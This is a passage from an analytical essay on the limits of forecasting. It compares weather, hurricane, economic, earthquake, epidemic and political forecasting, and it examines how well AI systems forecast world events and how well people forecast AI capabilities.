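The study is some evidence that politics has no single limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, like the two-week limit for weather. Forecasts about borders lost accuracy about 2.5 times as fast as forecasts about nuclear weapons, and forecasts 25 years ahead still showed some skill. In weather, too, the limit depends on what is being forecast. Lorenz expected that weekly averages of temperature and rain might be predictable further ahead than the daily pattern, and forecasters can predict slow changes in the tropical Pacific months ahead.

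### AI systems as forecasters of world events

Forecasting systems built on large language models offer a newer test of the ceiling view. They read far more than a person can, and developers can improve them every few months. If the best human forecasters are close to the limit, these systems should catch up with them and then stop improving.

A typical system works in stages. One built by the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters the results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability.

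Early claims that such systems matched superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. Metaculus distrusts these tests because a model may have read about the outcome in its training data or found it in a search. Tests on future events avoid this problem. One system scored 0.093 against 0.095 for a human crowd on 177 past questions, but it did not keep its lead on a different set of questions.

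ForecastBench uses such questions, half from data series like share prices and counts of conflict events, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, there would be a 41% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

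These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because the margins of error are wide. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from markets and websites. These questions often concern one-off events, so looking up past frequencies helps less.

Metaculus ran a separate contest between a team of its best professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A 20-point lead for the professionals means that if the bots gave that outcome 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. The table shows the bots' average score against the professionals, from Metaculus' reports.

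| Contest | Bots' score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–May 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no progress in the first four contests, then almost closed the gap with the professionals. Metaculus reports that the professionals still did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in spring 2026, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The near-tie therefore came from combining the bots' forecasts, as in weather ensembles.

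### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

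The objection still has merit. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that teams forecast better than people working alone.

Good Judgment also questions whether the market questions test political judgement, since they include one about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It cites an earlier finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was given. A system that copies the market can match the crowd without understanding the question. The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it.

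This objection applies only partly to the Metaculus contests, because their professionals forecast the same live questions as the bots, which kept the human scores up to date. Good Judgment itself cited those contests as evidence that the best humans led "by a large margin", but by spring 2026 the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Metaculus' questions cover sport, business and technology as well as politics, and most resolve within months, so the near-tie may not extend to wars or to events years away.

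### Ceiling or passing stage

In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock calls the ceiling an "optimal forecasting frontier". Forecasters can reduce both missed events and false alarms until they reach the frontier, where nobody can do any better. AI systems could be level with the best humans because both have reached it. Another possible explanation is that language models learn from human writing and can often see human forecasts, which would tend to keep them near the human level even if better forecasts were possible.

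A simple calculation helps to tell these explanations apart. If two forecasters give probabilities *a* and *b*, the Brier score of their average is

(average of their two scores) − ¼ × (average of (*a* − *b*)²).

Suppose a bot team and a human team both score 0.08, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. The average of their forecasts would score 0.08 − 0.04 ÷ 4 = 0.07. Two equally accurate forecasters who disagree therefore can't both be on the frontier, because their average beats each of them. If both had reached it using the same information, they would give the same probabilities.

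In spring 2026 the Metaculus bot and professional teams disagreed. The bots did better on questions with numerical answers and the professionals on questions with a fixed list of answers, although there were few questions of either kind. The disagreement is evidence that at least one team, and perhaps both, could have improved. It doesn't show by how much, because two forecasters can share a mistake that averaging their forecasts won't remove.

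The speed of recent gains also suggests that AI's lag behind human forecasters is temporary. In May 2026, Metaculus extrapolated the trend for simple bots, each built on a single model and prompt, and expected them to pass the professionals around June 2027. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected parity on ForecastBench around November 2026, and it went on to report parity about four months before that date. But progress could slow near the human level, as the institute has warned.

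AI systems may also ease the shortage of scored questions that slows human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a new system usually has at least 225 resolved data questions within about ten days. At that pace, developers would need less than three months to collect the 1,760 questions required to detect an improvement of 0.01, compared with fifteen years at the IARPA tournament's pace. Many of the ForecastBench questions overlap, so the true wait would be longer.

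Longer-range political questions remain the hardest test. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts of political events by three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. As the events resolve, researchers can score all the forecasters on the same questions. If the AI systems are more accurate than the experts, the experts had not reached the limit of how well politics can be predicted. Such a limit becomes a better explanation if everyone's forecasts converge and stop improving.

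## Fields that have some of these features but not others

Weather forecasting has every feature that the five explanations rely on, and political forecasting has little of any of them, so comparing the two can't show which feature made the difference. Fields with only some of the features can help separate their effects.

The explanations lead to different expectations about these fields. If feedback is enough, forecasters who are scored regularly should improve even without a sound model of their subject. If knowing the physical laws is enough, forecasters should improve even when they can't measure the starting conditions. If institutions create skill, a lasting agency that publishes its scores should bring progress on most subjects, but if they only follow skill, an agency should achieve little on a problem nobody knows how to solve. And if a subject is close to its limit of predictability,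 forecasters should make little progress whatever help they get.

### Hurricane track and intensity

The cleanest comparison is within meteorology, between the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its highest sustained wind speed). The same staff issue both forecasts every six hours and learn the results equally fast. After the season, they compare each forecast with their final reconstruction of the storm. The two forecasts therefore share the same institution and feedback, and the same physical laws govern track and intensity.

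Track forecasts improved about as steadily as forecasts of the large-scale weather. Five-day track forecasts in the 2010s were about as accurate as 36-hour forecasts in the 1970s (DeMaria 2020, *The Impact of Tropical Cyclone Research on Operational Forecasting*). Cangialosi, Blake and colleagues (2020) report that the average Atlantic track error had fallen by about two-thirds since the 1970s (*Recent Progress in Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center*).

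Intensity errors dropped only slightly from the 1970s until about 2010. The table gives the average errors for Atlantic storms in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h).

| Lead time | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 2 days | 15.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| 3 days | 18.8 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 5 days | no forecasts | 21.0 | 15.2 |

The two-day error fell by 4% from the 1990s to the 2000s and by 18% in the following decade. The centre's skill, measured against a baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, rose from 9% in the 1990s to 16% in the 2000s and 24% in the 2010s. Raw errors understate the earlier progress, possibly because storms in the 2000s were harder to forecast. The 1990s skill figure covers only lead times up to three days, so it isn't fully comparable with the others.

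*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification* (Cangialosi, 2021) compares a moving hurricane to a cork in a stream. The winds that carry the storm are large-scale and easy to measure, and global models forecast them well. Intensity depends more on what happens near the storm's centre, where the grids of those models were too coarse. Between 1996 and 2006, the National Hurricane Center had one regional model that calculated intensity from physical laws, and it did worse than the baseline. A statistical model that combined relationships in past data with a global model's forecast of the storm's surroundings beat the baseline by 6%. Forecasters knew the physical laws throughout this period, but their models couldn't yet apply them at a fine enough scale.

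### Did the hurricane programme cause the improvement?

In 2008 NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project, which Congress first funded the next year. Its goals included cutting average intensity errors by 20% in five years and by 50% in ten. The project missed some of its goals, but Cangialosi and colleagues consider it "undoubtedly part of the reason" for the gains of the 2010s. Its main success was a regional physics-based model called HWRF, which was the centre's most accurate single model of intensity two days ahead in 2013 and from 2015 to 2019. HWRF's developers reduced the grid spacing around the storm from 3 km to 2 km in 2015 and to 1.5 km in 2018.

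The programme is good evidence that institutions can create skill, because Congress paid for it after decades of nearly flat errors, but other changes around the same time make its effect hard to isolate. HWRF entered service in 2007, before the programme existed. A statistical model also introduced in 2007 gave the best two-day forecasts from 2008 to 2010, when the programme had barely begun. The centre also started averaging several intensity models in 2008. Better track forecasts may have helped too, since a storm's winds typically drop by about half in the first 12 hours after it moves inland. When DeMaria gave a statistical model the storm's true track instead of the forecast one, its intensity errors fell by up to 30%.

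The programme also tackled a problem that physicists already understood in principle. Its success suggests that money and organisation can speed up progress where a workable method exists, but it doesn't show that institutions can create skill in any field.

The latest Atlantic hurricane season shows how much the difficulty of forecasting varies from year to year. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez et al., 2026) found that intensity errors in 2025 were 40–50% above the previous five-year average at lead times from two and a half to five days. Storms strengthened by 30 knots or more within a day on 23 occasions. The forecasters' skill, which is measured against a baseline forecast, stayed near its record high because the baseline's errors rose by up to 90%. Track errors were below average. The previous year's report (Cangialosi and Martinez,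 2025) found record track accuracy at every lead time.

In 2025 the centre also used AI models in its operations for the first time. Google DeepMind's learned ensemble slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead and roughly matched the official intensity forecasts at most lead times. ECMWF's physics-based global model had little or no skill at forecasting intensity. DeepMind's results support the earlier evidence that a forecaster can work without explicit equations, given enough data from a stable system.

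The 2025 season's verifiers also found that, over five years, storm track forecasts were more accurate when U.S. coastal watches or warnings were in force. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to extra measurements, including those from aircraft that fly into the storms. Storms that threaten the coast may also be easier to forecast for other reasons, so the comparison supports the view that observations improve forecasts but doesn't prove it.

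### Economic growth and recessions

Economists have scores, data and lasting institutions, but no fixed equations. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, regularly analyses its past errors and uses them to estimate the uncertainty of its new forecasts (CBO 2023). CBO (2025) evaluates forecasts from as early as 1976 and compares them with the administration's and with two surveys of private forecasters. Few political forecasters have a comparable record of evaluating their forecasts.

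The record on recessions is nevertheless poor. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The table shows how the average private forecast changed as the year approached.

| Date of the forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth, in percentage points |
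|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 4.82 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 2.01 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 0.41 |

In April of the year before the one they were forecasting, private forecasters predicted 13 recessions, and only five of those happened. They also missed 148 recessions, so they were wrong 156 times in total. Always predicting "no recession" would have been wrong 153 times. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical to the private ones.

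That comparison is harsh, because the forecasters were asked to estimate growth, not to say whether a recession would come. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a slump may still expect positive growth on average. An and colleagues therefore also looked at how forecasts changed. Economists noticed that something was wrong and started lowering their forecasts around the middle of the year before a recession, but they did so in small steps and too slowly.

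Forecasters missed booms as well as recessions. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters lacked information rather than the incentive to predict recessions. That incentive could be weak because a false alarm would hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a correct warning would help it. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results, so hard-to-predict crises don't explain the failure.

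Economic forecasters have made little lasting progress. In *Has The Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, Heilemann and Stekler (2013) examined one-year-ahead forecasts of German growth and inflation from 1967 to 2010. Accuracy improved somewhat in the 1980s and 1990s and then returned to its 1970s level, a pattern they link to how much the economy was fluctuating. An and colleagues found that economists' forecasts in April of the recession year missed 24 of 83 recessions since the late 2000s, compared with 45 of 70 earlier ones. But many of the later recessions were part of one worldwide slump, which was hard to overlook by the spring of 2009.

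Drift may explain why economists can't simply learn from their errors. Earlier researchers found that forecasts of American growth made poor use of information about monetary policy, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, so correcting for this should have improved the forecasts. Croushore (2025) tried this using only data that forecasters had at the time and found the forecasts hard to improve. Patterns in past errors may change before anyone can use them, as they did in models of political instability, and some may have existed only by chance.

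Feedback on economic forecasts is also slower than it looks. The 44 years that Heilemann and Stekler studied in Germany produced only 44 yearly growth figures, and a typical country in An and colleagues' data had a recession about once every eight and a half years. Economists get regular feedback on ordinary growth but very little on the turning points that matter most. Their record therefore doesn't fully refute the feedback view, but it is stronger evidence against the view that a permanent institution with published scores is enough.

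### Earthquakes

Seismologists know the basic physics of earthquakes. Plates move, strain builds up along a locked fault, and the fault eventually slips. But the US Geological Survey says no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and it doesn't expect anyone to learn how in the foreseeable future. By its definition, a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude.

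The best-known attempt to predict an earthquake was at Parkfield, a small California town on the San Andreas fault, where moderate earthquakes had come at fairly regular intervals. In 1985 a national expert council approved an earthquake prediction for the first time. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, the prediction gave 95% confidence that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 would strike near the town before 1993. Researchers then filled the area with instruments to observe the lead-up to the earthquake.

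The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) reported in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that the instruments had recorded no obvious warning signs, and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still out of reach. Scientists disagree about how badly the original forecast failed. In *Comparison with the forecast*, the Californian earthquake network CISN credits it with some correct elements. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) call it unsuccessful, arguing that the earthquake differed in character from the predicted one, that the prediction was too vague, and that a simple baseline would also have led people to expect an earthquake like the one in 2004.

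Seismologists can measure ground movement to within millimetres by satellite, but they cannot observe faults nearly as well. Mental Floss' *Why Can't We Predict Earthquakes?* explains that nobody knows enough about the rock, fluids, temperatures and pressures at the depths where earthquakes start. Without those values, a physical model has no starting state. Weather forecasters would be in a similar position if they knew the equations of motion but could measure the air only at ground level.

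Faults may give a warning that instruments miss. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, the French geophysicists Bletery and Nocquet recall their 2023 finding, based on combined satellite positioning records from before earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, of signs that the faults began to slip slowly beforehand. The finding is still disputed. Even a real signal would not be enough to warn of a single earthquake if it showed up only in the average of many.

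Seismologists have done better at the more modest task of estimating the chance of earthquakes in an area over a short period. One earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, so a statistical model can forecast aftershocks without information about the stress on the fault. A network of research centres called CSEP tests such models on future earthquakes, under rules agreed in advance. By 2016 it had centres in California, New Zealand, Japan, China and Europe and was evaluating 442 models, according to *Recent Achievements of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Liukis, Werner and colleagues, 2016).

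*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* gives results for 27 of these models. From August 2007 to August 2018 they produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, which researchers compared with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. Newer models and those calibrated on smaller, far more common earthquakes did best.

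Seismologists have therefore improved their forecasts of small earthquakes, which are frequent. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more would normally include only about six of magnitude 5.95 or more. Eleven years of tests can show which model forecasts small earthquakes better, but they provide little evidence about the large ones that kill people.

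### Influenza and COVID-19

Epidemic forecasters get feedback almost as regularly as weather forecasters do. The CDC, the US public health agency, runs a contest called FluSight, in which teams predict weekly flu hospital admissions in each state. Teams submit a range of possible numbers with probabilities, and the agency compares each forecast with a simple baseline and with an ensemble of all the forecasts.

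Even so, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons* reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline. For the following winter, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that forecasters' ranges included the actual number of admissions least often on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. The ensemble has been among the most accurate forecasts, but CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 19, 2025* (2025), which combined 38 forecasts from 31 groups, warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes. Economists have similar trouble predicting turning points.

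Epidemiologists know the basic mechanism, which is that infected people infect others, but the rate is hard to get right. If each round of infection takes three days and each patient infects 1.2 others on average, new cases will multiply by about 5.5 in four weeks. If each patient infects 1.1 others, they will multiply by about 2.4. A forecaster who gets the rate slightly wrong can therefore miss the size of the wave by a factor of two. The rate also shifts as people change their behaviour or gain immunity, and a published forecast can change it if people respond by getting vaccinated or staying at home.

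*Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) lists the problems their team had in forecasting flu and COVID-19. Vaccination rates, virus strains and people's movements keep changing. The start, length and peak of the flu season vary, and COVID-19 has only a weak seasonal pattern. Hospitals' first reports are incomplete and later corrected. The data began in 2020, and the team excluded the first two seasons because the pandemic had distorted them, which left only two to train on.

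The weekly scores also contain less information than their number suggests. Forecasts for about 30 weeks in the states, Puerto Rico, Washington DC and the whole country give around 1,600 results a season at each lead time, but nearly all of them come from the same winter epidemic. A team that misjudges when the epidemic will peak will be wrong in most states at once and must wait a year to test a correction. The contest is too young to show whether forecasts improve over decades, especially since it only recently switched to forecasting hospital admissions.

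### Comparing the fields

The table sets these fields beside weather and politics. Several of the entries are judgements, and other writers might fill them in differently.

| Field | Feedback | Laws | Observations | Institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3–10 days ahead | Daily | Known | Dense and global | Permanent, with published scores | About one day of range gained per decade |
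| Hurricane track | Every six hours during storms | Known | Good | Permanent, with published scores | Error down by two-thirds from the 1970s to the 2010s |
| Hurricane intensity before 2010 | Every six hours during storms | Known, but models too coarse | Weaker inside the storm | Permanent, with published scores | Error almost flat |
| Hurricane intensity, 2010–19 | Every six hours during storms | Known, with finer models | Somewhat better | Dedicated programme added | Error down 18–28% at two to five days |
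| Economic growth and recessions | Regular for growth, rare for recessions | None fixed | Many, but late | Permanent, with published scores | No lasting gain in Germany; most recessions missed a year ahead |
| Prediction of large earthquakes | Very rare | Partly known | None of the stress at depth | Permanent agencies | No success |
| Next-day earthquake forecasts | Frequent | Statistical patterns | Good records of past earthquakes | Shared test centres | Newer models better |
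| Influenza | Weekly, but one epidemic a year | Partly known, with changing behaviour | Late and only a few seasons | Annual contest with published scores | Most models lost to the baseline in 2021–23 |
| Politics | Mostly slow or absent | None | Mainly news reports | Mostly short-lived | No improvement demonstrated |

Frequent feedback can't be the whole explanation, because hurricane forecasters got it equally for track and intensity but improved steadily only at track. Physical laws can't be the whole explanation either, because they govern both track and intensity, as well as large earthquakes, which forecasters have failed to predict. If permanent institutions with published scores were enough, economists would have improved more and intensity forecasts would not have stalled for so long.

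It is harder to judge how much observations matter, because none of these fields has excellent measurements of the present but lacks a way to calculate what follows. Economics comes closest, but its figures arrive late. There may also be a low ceiling on how well recessions and large earthquakes can be forecast, since nobody knows how predictable either is. But a flat record is weak evidence of a ceiling. Hurricane intensity forecasts showed little improvement in the thirty years before 2005, yet their errors began to fall within about five years.

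Weather and hurricane track forecasting have the longest records of steady improvement, and both have known laws and good measurements of the starting state. This fits an explanation that laws and measurements matter most in combination. But the same global models produce both sets of forecasts, so they are closer to one case than to two. Next-day earthquake forecasts improved without any calculation of the stress on the fault, which suggests that frequent events and stable statistical patterns can sometimes take the place of known laws.

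These nine rows are not enough to work out how much each feature contributes. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the table contains only a few. The features also tend to occur together, since governments pay for instruments where scientists can use the data. Finally, these fields are famous successes and failures, which writers on forecasting pick to illustrate a point. A random sample might include many fields with middling records, and it could change which features seem to matter.

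## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with both

Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do also shares only some features with weather forecasting. New results arrive often, and several organisations publish records and scores. But nobody has equations for AI progress, and the tests keep changing. Most questions are about benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), though some are about when AI will match people at nearly all work.

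METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure, the time horizon. It collects software and research tasks and measures or estimates how long skilled people need to complete them. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve of the system's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. A system with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person five hours, though the system itself may not work for that long. METR also calculates the horizon at 80% success, which is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) explains.

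### Fast results, except on distant questions

AI companies release new models every few months, and testers publish scores soon afterwards. A forecast of next year's best benchmark score can be checked within about a year, sooner than most of the forecasts Tetlock collected from political experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of AI experts every month, so it can score the same people repeatedly.

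These results give less information than the same number of independent results would. By January 2026, METR (2026) had tested 14 models on its latest set of tasks, and only 11 of them had been the best available when they came out. Even those 11 are not independent, because one new training technique can improve every company's models at once. By the cautious estimate given earlier, a weather service gets about 1,200 independent outcomes a year at each lead time. METR's series also had a long gap. On 6 October 2026, Metavert found that METR had last updated its chart on 8 May, and METR's next major results came on 20 November.

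Forecasters get almost no feedback on distant questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts made with other methods had also moved earlier. Economists revised their growth forecasts before recessions in a similar way, always in the same direction and too slowly. But the wording of a survey question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so part of any change may come from the wording.

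### Regularities instead of laws

AI forecasters can use scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as developers use more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues count these laws as useful evidence, along with trends in computing and investment. But researchers fitted these curves to past models, and the curves don't show which tasks a future model will be able to do. Meteorologists can apply Newton's laws to weather patterns nobody has seen before, whereas AI forecasters have to assume that the curves will keep their shape for future models.

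The time-horizon trend has even less theory behind it. In this respect it resembles Richardson's arms-race equation, which closely fitted the years before 1914 but gave absurd figures for the years after it. In METR's January 2026 data, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that pace continued for five more years, the horizon would double 14 more times, and by late 2030 a system would have an even chance of completing a task that takes one person more than 40 working years.

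Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, doubts that such a figure would mean much. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks that a team can do in parallel. A system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

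The pace of the trend also changes. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). By contrast, the laws governing the atmosphere stayed the same while weather forecasts improved.

### Records that don't join up

Researchers keep good records of the computing power used to train many AI models, and forecasters would like to know how much each increase improves capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked whether public data can answer that question, using records for 62 systems up to August 2026. Of these, 35 had weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that anyone could download. All 35 had a figure for training computation, but none had a METR time horizon. The other 27 were closed, and 19 of them, including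 every closed model from 2026, had no computation figure. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a computation figure and a time horizon. Weather forecasters would have a similar problem if they had pressure readings from one continent and wind readings from another.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. Sarma and colleagues report that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years. In December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, lists a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

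A score can depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, got a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software for running models and 99.9% with an adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, which can continue when a single test saturates. The ranking depends on which benchmarks it includes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

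### Who keeps the records

AI forecasters have more institutional support than most political forecasters. METR and Epoch AI measure models' capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus collect forecasts and score them. All four publish results, including some that embarrass forecasters. But they are young, no treaty protects them, and Sarma and colleagues call the field's infrastructure immature.

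The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in Costa's record, or 73%. Costa does not blame METR for this, but a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the record, and no comparable programme exists to reveal it. In weather prediction, nine centres make their global forecasts available, so each can compare its forecasts with the others'.

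Another weakness of AI forecasting is that AI companies decide what outsiders may see, whereas countries agreed to exchange essential weather data freely. In November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted.

### The 2022 tournament

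In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the questions were about AI progress over the following few years. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-range questions is evidence of accuracy on long-range ones, including estimates of catastrophic risk.

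By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the next group will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| AI question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
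| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters expected the slower progress of the two. The four misses should count as little more than one, though, because faster general progress in language models would raise all four results together.

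Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters' scepticism about new technology therefore made their forecasts more accurate on carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

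Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that either rule beat the forecasters on AI. Predicting no change would have been a bad forecast for the three benchmarks. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

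### The 2025 survey

Forecasters did better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to forecast several indicators for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised the best scores on two of the indicators. The table gives the results from Epoch AI, with the scores after o3 in brackets.

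| Indicator | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

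On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have been off by 30 points, so the median forecast had a skill of about 0.67 against that baseline. Extending the existing trend would have been harder to beat. Epoch AI attributes the Cybench miss partly to respondents who did not extend it. Others expected companies not to report high scores on a hacking test, to avoid scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting what companies would choose to publish, which is closer to a political question than a technical one.

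The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. Epoch AI estimates the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents often assumed revenue would double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Forecasters' accuracy over one year did not show who was right about the longer run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, if a group expecting human-level AI in 2030 forecasts benchmarks well, the world is roughly on track for that date. But respondents who expected it later did about as well on the survey. As Epoch AI notes, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing all human work.

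### The expert panel

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. A forecast of 14% corresponds to about two.

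Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours for the best model. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress that the panel had expected over about eight months came within three weeks.

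Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to the historical average but much longer than the recent one. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 131 days, as the 50% horizon had since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. The median expert also expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from Mythos, the horizon would reach 8 hours in early November 2026 if it doubled every 131 days, and by the end of January 2027 even if it doubled every 196 days.

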